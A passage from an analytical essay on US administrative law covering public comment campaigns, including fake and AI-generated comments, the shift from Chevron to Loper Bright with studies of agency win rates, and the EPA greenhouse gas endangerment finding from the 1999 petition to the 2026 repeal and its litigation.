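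A commenter's chance of success also depends on the request. *When Will They Listen?*, a study of rules with a large economic impact, found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. They granted more than half of the requests to clarify wording, but a significantly smaller share of the requests for substantive changes. Walters found a similar pattern among petitions.

Mass comment campaigns have done worse. Balla, Beck and colleagues (2022), in *Lost in the flood?*, examined 1,049 campaigns of identical or nearly identical comments in 22 EPA rulemakings between 2012 and 2017. In its responses to comments, the EPA mentioned the campaigns less often than other submissions. An earlier version of the research, *Lost in the Flood?* (2019), concluded that campaigns drew a limited procedural response and no substantive one. These findings don't prove that the EPA ignored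 good arguments, since a campaign may demand something that the statute or the administration has already ruled out. But they suggest that a group is unlikely to change an agency's priorities through the number of comments alone.

The threat of a lawsuit is supposed to make agencies listen to everyone. Wagner's *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings* tested this on 90 EPA rules that limit toxic air pollution. The public has an obvious interest in such rules, but the EPA and the regulated industries worked out most of them with no input from any other group. Only 8% of the rules, or about seven, reached a judgment in an appeals court.

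Public interest groups won almost every case they brought, often because the EPA had violated basic terms of the statute. But by the time of the study, the EPA had not issued revised versions of most of the rules that courts struck down. Wagner suspects that judicial review may even strengthen industry overall, because companies can more often afford to threaten a long lawsuit. Her evidence covers only one programme at one agency, but it weakens the assumption that someone will object when an agency gives the public's health too little weight.

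### False and machine-written comments

In 2017 the FCC proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some online traffic over the rest. Corcoran puts the number of comments at 21.7 million. New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake. A campaign funded by the broadband industry submitted about 8.5 million of them in favour of repeal, many under the names of real people without their consent. One college student used software to submit 7.7 million comments against repeal under invented names.

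False comments do the most harm when an agency uses comments to gauge what the public wants. They do less harm when the agency reads comments only for their arguments, because a false signature does not weaken a good argument, though sorting them still takes staff time. In 2023, Corcoran considered fraudulent and computer-generated comments relatively uncommon and found that agencies could generally identify them easily.

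That may not last, because agencies recognise organised campaigns largely by their repeated wording, and a language model can word each letter differently. In 2025 the air quality agency for the Los Angeles region, which is not subject to the APA, considered rules to reduce pollution from gas furnaces and water heaters. Opponents reportedly used an AI-assisted platform to send the agency more than 20,000 comments, and some of the supposed senders later said they had not written them. The agency's board rejected the rules that June. Board members had also heard objections about cost, so the comments may not have decided the vote.

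AI could also help people who have an objection but cannot write like a lawyer. If Cuéllar is right that agencies respond to sophistication, these people would be more likely to get an answer. But an agency that receives a million varied, well-argued letters will find it much harder to tell how many people hold the view, or whether anyone does. Mendelson's proposal to treat large numbers of comments as a sign of public concern depends on the agency being able to tell how many people the comments represent.

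### Making and repealing rules without comment

The APA defines rulemaking to include repeal, so an agency that wants to abolish a rule must normally publish a proposal and take comments, just as it did to create the rule. In April 2025 President Trump issued a memorandum telling agencies to identify existing rules that were unlawful under ten Supreme Court decisions and to repeal them without notice and comment where the good-cause exception allowed it. One of the ten was *Ohio v. EPA*, in which the Court ruled against the EPA for failing to answer comments.

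The argument for the memorandum is that comments are "unnecessary" if a rule is plainly illegal, because no comment could save it. This is reasonable when a court has already struck down the same rule, but much weaker when officials have to infer illegality from a decision about another agency or statute, since people can disagree about how far a precedent reaches. Courts have traditionally read the good-cause exception narrowly. An objector who loses the chance to comment can still sue over the repeal, but Wagner's figures suggest that few people will have the means.

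In early 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services used a different exception, the one in section 553 for rules about grants, benefits and contracts. Its predecessor had promised in 1971 to take comments on these rules anyway, and the department withdrew that promise. A separate statute still requires comments on many Medicare rules, and the department may invite comments on others. But a clinic that thinks a new grant rule favours the wrong patients may now not see the rule until it is final.

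## Judicial deference from Chevron in 1984 to Loper Bright and after

People who tell an agency in comments that it has misread its statute can often make the same argument in court. The Supreme Court set the rule for such cases in Chevron in 1984 and replaced it in Loper Bright in 2024. The change matters to anyone who disputes an agency's aims, because these disputes often depend on the meaning of a word or two in the statute.

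### The meaning of "stationary source"

In 1977 Congress amended the Clean Air Act. States whose air still failed national standards now had to require a permit, with strict conditions, for any new or modified "major stationary source" of pollution. Congress did not make clear whether a source was a whole factory or each polluting machine inside it.

Suppose a steelworks wants to install a furnace that will emit 150 tons of a pollutant a year and shut down an old one that emits the same amount. If each furnace counts as a separate source, the new one needs a permit and must meet the lowest achievable emission rate. If the whole steelworks counts as one source, its total emissions do not rise, so the company needs no permit. People called this plantwide approach the "bubble" because regulators treated the factory as if it were under a single bubble.

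In August 1980 the EPA rejected the bubble for areas with dirty air. It required a permit for a significant increase in emissions from one piece of equipment, even if cuts elsewhere in the plant fully offset it. In 1981 a new administration began to re-examine regulatory burdens across the government, and by October the EPA had decided to let states use the bubble. It argued that the 1980 rule discouraged companies from replacing old, dirty equipment. The Natural Resources Defense Council and two other groups sued. The D.C. Circuit ruled for them, reasoning that the permit programme was supposed to improve the air, not just keep it from getting worse.

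The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chevron U.S.A. Inc. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (1984) reversed that ruling without dissent. Justice John Paul Stevens set out two steps for judges who review an agency's reading of a statute it administers. They first ask whether Congress has directly addressed the precise question. If it has, the court and the agency must both follow Congress. If the statute is silent or ambiguous, judges must uphold the agency's reading as long as it is reasonable, even if they would have chosen a different one. Stevens found nothing in the text or history of the Act that settled what a "source" was, and he considered the EPA's answer reasonable, so the Court upheld the bubble.

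Stevens explained why the choice belonged to the agency. Congress wanted both cleaner air and economic growth but had not decided how to balance them in this situation. It may have preferred to leave the decision to experts, never considered the question, or been unable to agree, and Stevens thought it did not matter which. Judges have no constituency, while agency officials work under a President who answers to voters, so officials may rely on the administration's view of wise policy. He suspected that the environmental groups were using the courts to continue a policy fight they had lost at the agency. If a challenge was really about the wisdom of the agency's policy, he wrote, it had to fail.

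When the EPA chose a meaning for "source", it also decided how to weigh economic growth against clean air. Chevron deference therefore protected both an agency's reading of its purposes and its ranking of them. Citizens who wanted a different ranking had little to gain from a lawsuit over an ambiguous word, but they could hope that the next administration would read the word differently.

### The single best reading

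In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court overruled Chevron. Fishing companies had challenged a National Marine Fisheries Service rule that lower courts upheld under Chevron. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six justices, relied on section 706 of the APA, which requires reviewing courts to "decide all relevant questions of law". The section also requires courts to review an agency's policies and some of its factual findings deferentially, but it does not require deference on questions of law. Roberts concluded that judges must use their independent judgment on those questions, even when a statute is ambiguous.

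The Court had come to justify Chevron by presuming that Congress wanted agencies to resolve ambiguities in statutes, a presumption Roberts called a fiction. He argued that many ambiguities are accidental and that judges routinely resolve them in cases that involve no agency. In his view, every statute has a single best meaning, which Congress fixes when it enacts the law and which judges can find with the ordinary tools of interpretation. He wrote that if a reading "is not the best, it is not permissible", so judges can no longer uphold an agency's reading merely because it is reasonable.

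An agency's view can still influence the judge. In *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), the Supreme Court held that the weight of an agency's view depends on how thoroughly the agency considered the question, how sound its reasoning is, and whether it has been consistent. These factors give the view "power to persuade, if lacking power to control". Lawyers call this weight Skidmore respect. Roberts added that a reading may be especially useful if the agency adopted it around the time Congress passed the statute and has kept to it, or if it rests on facts within the agency's expertise.

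Sometimes the best reading of a statute is that Congress delegated discretion to the agency, within limits. Roberts described several ways Congress does this. It may tell an agency to define a term, as it did when it required nuclear companies to report any "substantial safety hazard, as defined by regulations". It may let an agency fill in the details of a scheme. It may also use a flexible word such as "reasonable" or "appropriate", as in the requirement that the EPA regulate certain pollution from power plants if it finds this "appropriate and necessary". A judge then decides where the agency's discretion ends and, under the arbitrary-and-capricious review of *State Farm*, whether the agency reasoned adequately within it.

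Roberts also protected earlier decisions. Rulings that upheld specific agency actions under Chevron, including the one that found the bubble lawful, remain precedents, and a litigant cannot have them overturned just by pointing out that the court relied on Chevron.

### Should judges settle choices between aims?

Justice Elena Kagan, in dissent, defended Chevron with examples from real cases. In one, Congress had told the Interior Department and the FAA to reduce aircraft noise over the Grand Canyon and provide for "substantial restoration of the natural quiet". The statute did not specify how much noise is compatible with natural quiet, in how much of the park, or for how many hours a day. Kagan did not believe Congress had fixed a single best answer to such questions. Some call for technical knowledge, and others require a choice between competing goods. She thought Congress would usually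 want the choice made by officials who know the programme and report to an elected President.

Roberts agreed that Congress generally leaves policymaking to political actors, but he denied that resolving an ambiguity is policymaking. He wrote that judges interpret the text regardless of their own policy preferences. He also asked how a judge applying Chevron was supposed to know when to stop looking for the best meaning and defer to the agency. After forty years, judges still disagreed about how unclear a statute had to be to require deference.

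This is a serious objection to Chevron, but Roberts's own test has a similar weakness. One judge could treat "substantial" in the Grand Canyon law as a flexible word like "reasonable" and let officials weigh quiet against air tours, while another could treat it as a legal standard that the court must define. Careful judges could disagree about which reading is right, and the reading they choose determines who sets the balance. Kagan's argument from accountability is also limited, because a President's responsibility to voters does not establish that Congress gave the choice to the President's officials. Her argument is strongest where the statute plainly requires someone to compare one good with another.

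### Major questions and old rules

The Supreme Court had taken some of the largest questions away from agencies before it overruled Chevron. Under the major questions doctrine, judges expect Congress to grant powers of great economic and political significance expressly, and doubt that it would do so through vague terms or modest words. Kagan cites three decisions from 2022 and 2023, on workplace health, climate change and student loans, in which she thinks the Court replaced an agency's judgment with its own.

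The doctrine helps people who think an agency has taken on an aim too large for its statute, but hinders those who want an agency to use an old statute against a danger Congress did not foresee. The latter may have a plausible reading of broad statutory language and still lose because Congress did not address so important a matter clearly enough.

In the same term as *Loper Bright*, the Court made it easier to challenge old rules. A person generally has six years to challenge a rule under the APA. In *Corner Post v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2024), the Court held that this period starts when the rule injures the person who sues, not when the agency issues the rule. Bressman and Stack (2025) note in *Regulatory Settlement, Stare Decisis, and Loper Bright* that a new entity can therefore challenge a rule that has been in force for decades. If no court has ruled on the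 agency's reading of the statute before, the judge will review it without Chevron deference. An older competitor subject to the same rule may have run out of time to sue.

### How agencies have fared in the lower courts

Goodwin and Holm (2026), in *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts*, examined 91 cases from the first 14 months after *Loper Bright*. They wrote for the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that supports strong regulation. Agencies won 52 of the cases (57%). A "win" means the court accepted the agency's reading of the statute, even if it rejected the rule for another reason.

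| How the court resolved the question | Cases | Agency wins | Share won |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier ruling controlled | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| The text was unambiguous | 19 | 4 | 21% |
| Congress had delegated discretion | 18 | 16 | 89% |
| The court chose the best reading and used Skidmore factors | 15 | 8 | 53% |
| The court chose the best reading without Skidmore factors | 34 | 19 | 56% |
| All cases | 91 | 52 | 57% |

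Goodwin and Holm give the share for unambiguous texts as 19%, but 4 of 19 is 21%. The Skidmore factors seem to have made little difference to who won. Delegated discretion mattered far more, and without the 18 cases involving it, agencies would have won just under half.

Goodwin and Holm suggest that agencies should argue that their statutes give them discretion, while opponents should argue that the text is clear. This is sensible advice, but the figures probably overstate how much it would help. A judge who is convinced that an agency is wrong may call the text unambiguous for that reason, so the finding that the text is clear may result from the agency's defeat rather than cause it.

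*Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (Barnett and Walker, 2017), the usual benchmark for the Chevron period, covers 1,558 agency interpretations that federal appeals courts reviewed from 2003 to 2013. Agencies won 77.4% of the time when judges applied Chevron, 56.0% when they applied Skidmore, and 38.5% when they reviewed without deference. The 57% in the newer study looks like a drop of about 20 percentage points from the 77.4% under Chevron.

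Part of that drop comes from comparing different kinds of cases. The 77.4% leaves out every interpretation where judges decided not to apply Chevron. Agencies won 71% of all the interpretations in the study, which shrinks the drop to about 14 points. Even the 71% covers only published appeals court opinions that cited Chevron, and Barnett and Walker counted interpretations, while Goodwin and Holm counted cases. Agencies probably wrote many of the rules in the newer cases while they still expected deference. There are also only 91 of those cases, so the result would move by more than five points if five of them had been decided the other way.

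The two studies suggest that judges may now find less often that an agency has a choice, but defer about as much as before when they do. Under Chevron, judges reached the second step for 70% of the interpretations to which they applied the doctrine, and agencies won 93.8% of those. In the new cases, judges found delegated discretion in only 18 of 91, but agencies have done almost as well in those 18.

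In *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026), Ryan Mulvey replied for the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, another advocacy group, which welcomes *Loper Bright*. He reads the lower win rate as evidence that Chevron had encouraged agencies to go beyond their statutes. He also rejects the idea that a court must first find a statute ambiguous, since Roberts told judges to find the best reading in every case. Mulvey is right about the opinion, but Goodwin and Holm were describing what lower courts do. He accepts that determined judges could use delegated discretion to bring back something like Chevron, but thinks courts now examine the limits of an agency's power more closely.

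Mulvey also notes that it is unclear whether an older decision upholding a rule under Chevron protects only that rule or the reading of the statute behind it. Lower courts have not settled that question, or whether Roberts's assurance covers appeals court decisions as well as the Supreme Court's own. The answers could determine whether an agency may replace an old rule with one based on a different reading.

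The two groups also disagree about what the change means for democracy. Goodwin has called *Loper Bright* "anti-democratic", while Mulvey calls it a democratic corrective because it makes Congress responsible for the law. Win rates cannot settle this dispute, since an agency may lose because it exceeded the power Congress gave it or because a judge misread the statute.

### Does the doctrine change who wins?

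In *Deference Realities* (2026), Stiglitz doubts that rules about deference have much effect on results. He studied about 500,000 published decisions of the Supreme Court and the federal appeals courts since 1875. Legal experts labelled a sample, and he used language models trained on those labels to identify whether agencies won. Agencies won about 60% of the time in the appeals courts in each period he compared, which were the years before the late 1930s, from then until 1984, and under Chevron. He also compared shorter periods around each change in the law and made some comparisons between decisions by the same judges. He found no consistent link between more deference and more agency wins.

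Both this result and the large gap that Barnett and Walker found can be true, though they seem to conflict. Barnett and Walker compared cases in which judges applied Chevron with cases in which the same courts did not. A judge who disliked an agency's reading could decline to apply Chevron or declare the statute clear, so some of the gap reflects what judges already thought of the agency's position. Stiglitz avoids this problem by comparing whole periods, but he then has to separate Chevron's effect from everything else that changed in the 1980s, including who the judges were. Chevron applied to every federal court at once, so he has no unaffected courts to use as a comparison.

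Agencies may also have changed their behaviour, and Stiglitz uses a simple model to show how this could hide an effect. Let *x*, a number from 0 to 1, measure how boldly an agency reads its statute. Each judge upholds only readings below a certain limit. If judges' limits are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the agency wins with probability 1 − *x*. An agency that values boldness, but gains nothing if it loses, will maximise *x*(1 − *x*), so it chooses *x* = 0.5 and wins half the time.

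Now suppose that deference raises every judge's limit by 0.2. The agency would win 70% of the time if it kept its old reading, but it maximises *x*(1.2 − *x*) by moving to *x* = 0.6, where it wins 60%. The win rate reflects only half the effect of deference, because the agency uses the other half to adopt a bolder reading.

Officials' accounts suggest that agencies adapt this way. Law & Liberty's *Do Judicial Deference Doctrines Actually Matter?* describes a survey of 128 people who draft agency rules. They reported thinking about *Chevron* often and indicated that their agencies interpreted statutes more aggressively when they expected courts to defer. If *Loper Bright* makes agencies more cautious, their win rate could rise again without judges becoming any friendlier to them.

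Stiglitz suspects that practical limits matter more than doctrine. Judges do not have time to work through every routine statutory question from scratch, so they have reason to accept the agency's answer. In the few cases they care about, they can usually reach the result they want under any doctrine. His findings are good evidence against predictions that agencies will suddenly start losing nearly every case, but they are less informative about the ambitious readings that agencies may now decide not to try.

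### How often agencies changed their readings

Roberts also objected that Chevron let an agency replace one reasonable reading of a statute with another, which left people to plan in "an eternal fog of uncertainty". The standard example is the FCC, which has different powers over an "information service" and a "telecommunications service" and moved broadband internet back and forth between the two categories as administrations changed.

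Bressman and Stack tested whether this was typical. They found 96 decisions from 2004 to 2024 in which the D.C. Circuit had upheld an agency's reading at Chevron's second step, then traced what the agencies later did with the rules. Agencies later reversed only three of the rules, meaning that they adopted a wholly inconsistent reading. They amended their rules fairly often, but mostly to correct errors, add detail or respond to new facts.

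The study covers only one court and only notice-and-comment rules. Some of the decisions came late in the period, which left agencies little time to change course. The study also leaves out readings that no court had upheld at the second step, so it would not have counted the EPA's 1981 change of position on the bubble. Even so, a total of three reversals is hard to reconcile with the idea that agencies routinely changed their readings at will. Bressman and Stack argue that courts should therefore be very reluctant to reopen decisions that upheld rules under Chevron.

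The finding also suggests that citizens rarely benefited from an agency's freedom to change its reading of a statute, at least after a court had approved a rule. That freedom mattered most in a few prominent disputes where the two political parties wanted the agency to pursue different aims.

### What changes for someone who disputes an aim

Someone who thinks an agency has misunderstood the purpose of its statute now has a better chance in court, because she has to persuade the judge only that her reading is better, not that the agency's is unreasonable, as *Chevron* required. Under today's rule, the environmental groups in *Chevron* could have argued on equal terms with the agency that a programme to improve the air should not exempt new machinery just because total pollution stays the same. They might still have lost, since the justices found little in the Act that pointed either way.

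But when citizens persuade an agency to adopt a new reading of a statute, that reading is now less secure in court. Suppose petitioners or commenters convince an agency that an old statute covers a new problem. Under Chevron, a court would uphold their reading if it was reasonable. Now the judge must agree that it has been the best reading since Congress passed the statute. The agency's change of mind may even count against it, because consistency is one of the Skidmore factors. Goodwin and Holm found a few courts that used those factors against an agency.

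Net neutrality supporters persuaded the FCC to restore the rules in 2024, but in 2025 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, read the statute for itself and struck the rules down. A future FCC that agrees with the supporters cannot adopt their reading again and expect courts to defer to it. They would have to persuade Congress to change the law or another court to read it differently. An agency can also give up a power by arguing that the best reading of the statute does not grant it, as the EPA did when it repealed climate rules in 2026.

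*Loper Bright* changes least for people who accept an agency's reading of a statute but want the agency to weigh its purposes differently. The library that wants more of the universal-service fund could ask a judge to decide what one of the statute's six principles means. But Congress told the FCC to define an "evolving level" of service, and a judge would probably treat much of that task as delegated discretion. A judge would probably do the same when Congress tells an agency to do what is "appropriate", so the agency would still do most of the weighing.

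## US climate regulation from the 1999 petition to the 2026 repeal

The American dispute over greenhouse gases has involved most of these tools. Since 1999, environmental groups, companies and states have petitioned the EPA about the gases, commented on its proposals and sued over its reading of the Clean Air Act. The agency has reversed its position twice, and Congress has not changed the disputed clause in that time.

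That clause is section 202(a)(1), which Congress first enacted in 1965 and last amended in 1977. It requires the EPA to set standards for "any air pollutant" from new motor vehicles if the Administrator judges that the emissions help to create "air pollution" that can reasonably be expected to endanger public health or welfare. Few people object to that purpose, but there is disagreement about whether it covers harm that reaches people through the climate.

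### The petition of 1999

In October 1999, 19 environmental organisations petitioned the EPA to regulate carbon dioxide, methane, nitrous oxide and hydrofluorocarbons from new vehicles. They argued that the Clean Air Act already gave the agency the power and the duty to do so. The EPA received nearly 50,000 comments and denied the petition in September 2003, according to its *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026).

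The agency argued that the gases were not "air pollutants" under the Act, partly because it had used the Act mainly against pollution at or near ground level. It added that it would refuse to regulate them even if it had the power. It said vehicle standards would interfere with the road safety agency's fuel economy programme and would be piecemeal, whereas President George W. Bush preferred voluntary action, research and international negotiation.

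The EPA was therefore defending both its reading of the statute and the weight it gave to climate change relative to other aims. In 2005 a divided D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal as a proper use of the Administrator's discretion.

### *Massachusetts v. EPA*

In April 2007 the Supreme Court reversed that decision, 5–4. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, had to establish that at least one petitioner had standing to sue, which was difficult because climate change affects nearly everyone. He relied on Massachusetts, which was losing state-owned coastal land to the rising sea. He gave the state "special solicitude" because it cannot negotiate its own treaties on emissions and has little power to regulate new cars, and because Congress had provided a right to challenge the EPA's refusals in court.

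The EPA replied that American vehicles contribute too little to a global problem for standards to help Massachusetts. Stevens answered that agencies rarely solve large problems "in one fell regulatory swoop" and that slowing the rise in emissions would still reduce the risk. Chief Justice John Roberts, in dissent, found the injury speculative and its link to new American cars too weak. He would have dismissed the case and left the complaint to Congress and the President. Because only one challenger needed standing, the environmental groups benefited from having a coastal state on their side.

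Stevens then found that greenhouse gases fell within Congress's definition of an air pollutant as "any air pollution agent" that enters the ambient air. He had "little trouble concluding" that section 202(a)(1) authorised the EPA to regulate emissions of these gases from new vehicles if it judged that they contributed to climate change. He thought Congress had used broad language so that the Act would not become obsolete as circumstances and scientific knowledge changed. In a second dissent, Justice Antonin Scalia argued that the definition did not clearly include gases that occur naturally in the air.

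The majority also rejected the EPA's policy reasons. Congress had told the Administrator to judge whether emissions endanger people, which did not depend on Bush's preference for voluntary programmes. The EPA could refuse to regulate if it found that the gases did not contribute to climate change, or if it reasonably explained why it could not decide, for example because the science was too uncertain. Either way, it had to ground its "reasons for action or inaction in the statute".

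The petitioners succeeded where Exhaustless, the company that wanted more competition at New York's airports, later failed. Congress had made the EPA's duty to regulate depend on a factual question, so the agency could not refuse to address that question because it preferred other work. But the Court did not order the EPA to find that greenhouse gases are dangerous, and it left open whether policy concerns could influence the agency's response if it made that finding.

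### The finding of 2009 and the ruling of 2012

The Bush administration never made the finding. In 2008 the EPA published an early notice asking for comments. In it, the Administrator warned that regulating greenhouse gases under the Act could bring "an unprecedented expansion of EPA authority". The Obama administration took office in January 2009, proposed the finding in April and completed it in December, just over ten years after the petition.

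The endangerment finding had two parts. The Administrator found that the worldwide concentration of six greenhouse gases endangers health and welfare, mostly indirectly, through effects such as heat waves, ozone formation, extreme weather and rising seas. She also found that American vehicles contribute to that concentration, because they emit four of the gases and accounted for 4.3% of annual global emissions. She conceded that the EPA would usually expect a larger share when it dealt with local pollution, but reasoned that if every country and industry could excuse itself as too small to matter, nobody would be responsible for the total. The EPA issued its first greenhouse gas standards for cars the following year.

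Industry groups and several states challenged the finding in *Coalition for Responsible Regulation v. EPA* and lost in the D.C. Circuit in 2012. The judges read *Massachusetts* as barring the agency from declining to regulate on policy grounds, so the EPA did not have to consider how awkward or costly the resulting rules might be. Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, was one of two judges who dissented when the full court refused to rehear the case.

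Opponents also petitioned the EPA, asking it to reconsider the finding, and it refused in 2010 and again in 2022. They had more success when the agency extended its climate programme beyond vehicles, although neither of the Supreme Court rulings that followed overturned the finding on vehicles. In 2014 the Court largely rejected the EPA's attempt to require permits for factories and power plants because of their greenhouse gas emissions. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it applied the major questions doctrine and held that Congress had not clearly authorised the agency to shift electricity generation away from fossil fuels.

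### The repeal of February 2026

On the day he took office in January 2025, President Trump told the EPA to report on whether the endangerment finding was lawful and should continue to apply. Within a month, Administrator Lee Zeldin recommended reconsidering it. The agency published a proposal on 1 August 2025 and the final repeal on 18 February 2026. The repeal abolished the finding and every greenhouse gas standard for vehicles from the 2012 model year onward.

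The EPA now concludes that it never had the power to adopt greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. Its main argument is that "air pollution" in section 202(a)(1) of the Clean Air Act means pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure, as smog does. On this reading, carbon dioxide may still be an air pollutant under the Act's general definition, but the EPA may not regulate it under this clause for its effect on the global climate. The agency had invoked the clause in at least fifteen final rules before 2009, all aimed at local or regional problems.

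It also argues that the text bars the Administrator from issuing a finding of danger without working out the standards that must follow. It argues that the text further requires emissions from new American vehicles to contribute to the same pollution that creates the danger, and that the 2009 finding did not meet this requirement because it relied on worldwide emissions.

The EPA cites *Loper Bright* in support of these arguments. In 2009 the agency partly justified its approach by citing the statute's silence, but it now says that silence and ambiguity can no longer expand its power. It also relies on the ruling's premise that a statute's meaning is fixed at enactment, and argues that new climate science therefore cannot change what Congress authorised between 1965 and 1977. The EPA adds that the national response to climate change is a major question, which Congress did not clearly hand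 over when it told the agency to "prescribe" vehicle standards.

The last argument is that the standards were futile. The EPA estimated through modelling that eliminating all greenhouse gas emissions from American vehicles, old and new, would make the world about 0.037°C cooler and the sea about 1.4 centimetres lower in 2100 than otherwise. By comparison, measured global temperature varied by 0.14°C between 2016 and 2025.

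That comparison is weaker than it looks, because year-to-year variation tends to average out, while a lower long-term temperature would persist. Almost any single source of greenhouse gases would also look negligible by this test, as the Administrator argued in 2009. Still, the estimate gives the agency a reason to repeal the standards even if a court decides that the agency has the power to keep them.

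### What the agency did with 572,000 comments

Before it finalized the repeal, the EPA held four days of hearings with more than 600 speakers and received about 572,000 written comments from more than 31,000 separate entities and 169 mass letter campaigns. Some commenters asked for a comment period of up to six months, but the agency allowed about seven weeks.

The largest share of the comments concerned climate science. The proposal had offered an alternative ground for repeal, that the scientific record no longer supported the finding. It had drawn on a report by five scientists whom the Department of Energy had recruited. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine submitted a new report in response. In January 2026 a federal court ruled that the department's group had violated the law on open meetings, public records and balanced membership, according to the Harvard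 Environmental and Energy Law Program's timeline.

EPA did not rely on the group's report in the final repeal, and it cites commenters' concerns as one reason. It also dropped the scientific argument for the repeal altogether and declared comments about that argument outside the scope of the decision. The comments may therefore have helped remove one argument for the repeal, but commenters got no full answer on whether greenhouse gases are dangerous.

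An agency does not ordinarily have to answer objections to an argument it has abandoned. That rule had a considerable effect here, because an agency that says it has no power over a danger does not have to decide how serious the danger is. The EPA treated economic objections in much the same way. Commenters said that companies had invested $211 billion in reliance on the standards, largely in electric vehicles. The agency disputed how much of this investment the standards had caused, and added that no investment could give it a power Congress had withheld.

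### Two readings of "air pollution"

The case for the EPA's new reading is mainly historical. Members of Congress wrote the clause with smog and other familiar pollutants in mind, and for four decades the agency used it only against such pollutants. Opponents of the 2009 finding also pointed out that Congress had written separate provisions for cross-border pollution and ozone depletion. They could ask why Congress needed those provisions if section 202(a)(1) already covered worldwide harms.

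*Massachusetts*, however, is a formidable obstacle. The EPA says that the case concerned only the words "air pollutant" and the denial of a petition. But Congress defined an air pollutant as an "air pollution agent", so it is hard to see how carbon dioxide can be an air pollutant if the harm it causes is not air pollution. Stevens also held directly that the clause authorised the EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from new vehicles because of climate change. He read the statute without deferring to the agency, so the end of Chevron deference does not undermine his conclusion.

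The Act's definition of "welfare" also helps the challengers, because it includes effects on "weather" and "climate." The EPA can reply that the definition determines which harms count, not which kinds of pollution the agency may regulate to prevent them. It can also cite the 2014 ruling, in which the Court held that "air pollutant" can have a narrower meaning in some parts of the Act than in others.

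Under existing precedent, the challengers have the better argument about the agency's power over vehicles, but the Supreme Court can narrow or overrule its precedents. None of the five justices in the 2007 majority is still on the Court, and Roberts wrote one of the dissents.

### Power plants

The February repeal covered only vehicles, because the EPA regulates power plants under a different section of the Act. In September 2026 the agency also repealed the greenhouse gas standards for power plants. The Biden administration had required coal plants and some gas plants to capture and store part of their carbon dioxide. Law360's *EPA Repeals Power Plant Greenhouse Gas Rule* reports that the agency separately suggested it should not regulate the electricity sector's greenhouse gases at all.

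*Losing the Endangerment Finding*, from the research institute Resources for the Future, estimates that the two repeals will lead to dirtier air and the loss of about $780 billion in health benefits, in addition to the damage from climate change. For power plants, it estimates that the lost health benefits alone are more than double the EPA's estimate of the savings. These figures do little to rebut the argument that Congress gave the EPA no power to weigh health against cost, though they would matter a great deal if the dispute were about how to weigh them.

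### The lawsuits

Seventeen health and environmental organisations sued over the vehicle repeal on the day the EPA published it, according to Jones Day's *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026). Eighteen young people and an electric-vehicle trade association filed their own suits that week. Twenty-four states and about a dozen counties and cities sued together on 19 March. The D.C. Circuit combined the states' case with the others the next day, according to the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Commonwealth of Massachusetts v. EPA*.

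The Clean Air Act generally lets challengers raise in court only the objections they made during the comment period. If the grounds for an objection arose later, they must first petition the agency to reconsider. In April 2026 two groups of challengers petitioned the EPA to reconsider. They argued that the agency had relied on technical analyses done after comments closed, so the final rule was not a logical outgrowth of the proposal.

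The court case has moved slowly, partly at the challengers' request. In April they asked the court to postpone its call for briefing proposals, according to the Climate Litigation Database. On 22 April the judges set deadlines only for preliminary motions and said they would turn to the main briefs after resolving them (Menton 2026, *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update*). In May some challengers asked the court to suspend the repeal while the case is pending, and on 29 July many of them asked it to pause the case for 30 days because of the changed futility analysis.

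In mid-August the D.C. Circuit had still not ruled on pending motions or scheduled briefs on the merits, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on Watts Up With That?, a site critical of climate regulation. By early December no court had decided whether the repeal was lawful.

Menton, a blogger who supports the repeal, thinks the court will probably let the case drag on, perhaps until a new President takes office in 2029. He suspects the challengers filed their May motions mainly to gain a few months. The challengers do have a reason to wait, given the present Supreme Court. But their complaint about undisclosed analysis is serious, because courts since the smoked whitefish case have required agencies to show commenters the data behind a rule.

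In a separate case already before the Supreme Court, *Suncor v. Boulder*, the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, are suing Suncor Energy and Exxon Mobil under state law for damages over climate change. The companies want the justices to end the suit. The ruling could decide whether more than two dozen similar claims go ahead (Kusnetz 2026, *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*). The Court heard argument on 5 October 2026 and had not ruled by early December. *The Supreme Court Splinters in an Important Climate Case* (Ford 2026) considered the outcome open.

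The repeal has complicated the government's position in that case, although the repeal itself is not at issue. The Justice Department supports the oil companies and argues that state courts would "supplant EPA as the primary domestic regulator" of greenhouse gases. Chemnick (2026), in *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump's next climate rollback*, points out that this is hard to reconcile with the EPA's claim that it has no such role. The department noted in its brief that the EPA had not repealed its separate finding for power plants and other stationary sources. But a few weeks before oral argument, the EPA suggested that it should not regulate greenhouse gases from power plants either. The government can still argue that the Constitution reserves interstate and international pollution to federal authorities, but the climate lawyer Michael Gerrard thinks the repeal has weakened its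 case.

### What the petitioners gained

The petitioners of 1999 changed how the EPA read its own purpose without new legislation, but they needed a Supreme Court ruling and a change of President. The Bush administration lost in 2007 and still did not make the endangerment finding, and a new administration might have adopted the broader reading under *Chevron* even without the lawsuit. The ruling made that reading more durable. It helped the finding survive in 2012, and in 2026 it prevented the EPA from simply repeating its 2003 argument. Opponents of the finding also depended on elections. The agency rejected their petitions twice, then repealed the finding once a President agreed with them.

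The EPA reversed the finding by the same procedure it had used to adopt it. Whether a later administration can use that procedure to restore the finding depends on which of the agency's arguments the courts accept. If the courts hold only that the EPA erred in 2009 by issuing the finding without standards, the agency could issue both together. If they accept only the futility argument, the agency could reissue the finding with a different analysis. But if they agree that "air pollution" excludes harm through the global climate, or that Congress never clearly authorized the agency to decide so large a question, a new petition could not restore the old reading, and its supporters would have to persuade Congress to change the Act.

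## Public comment on the goal of organ allocation formulas since 2003

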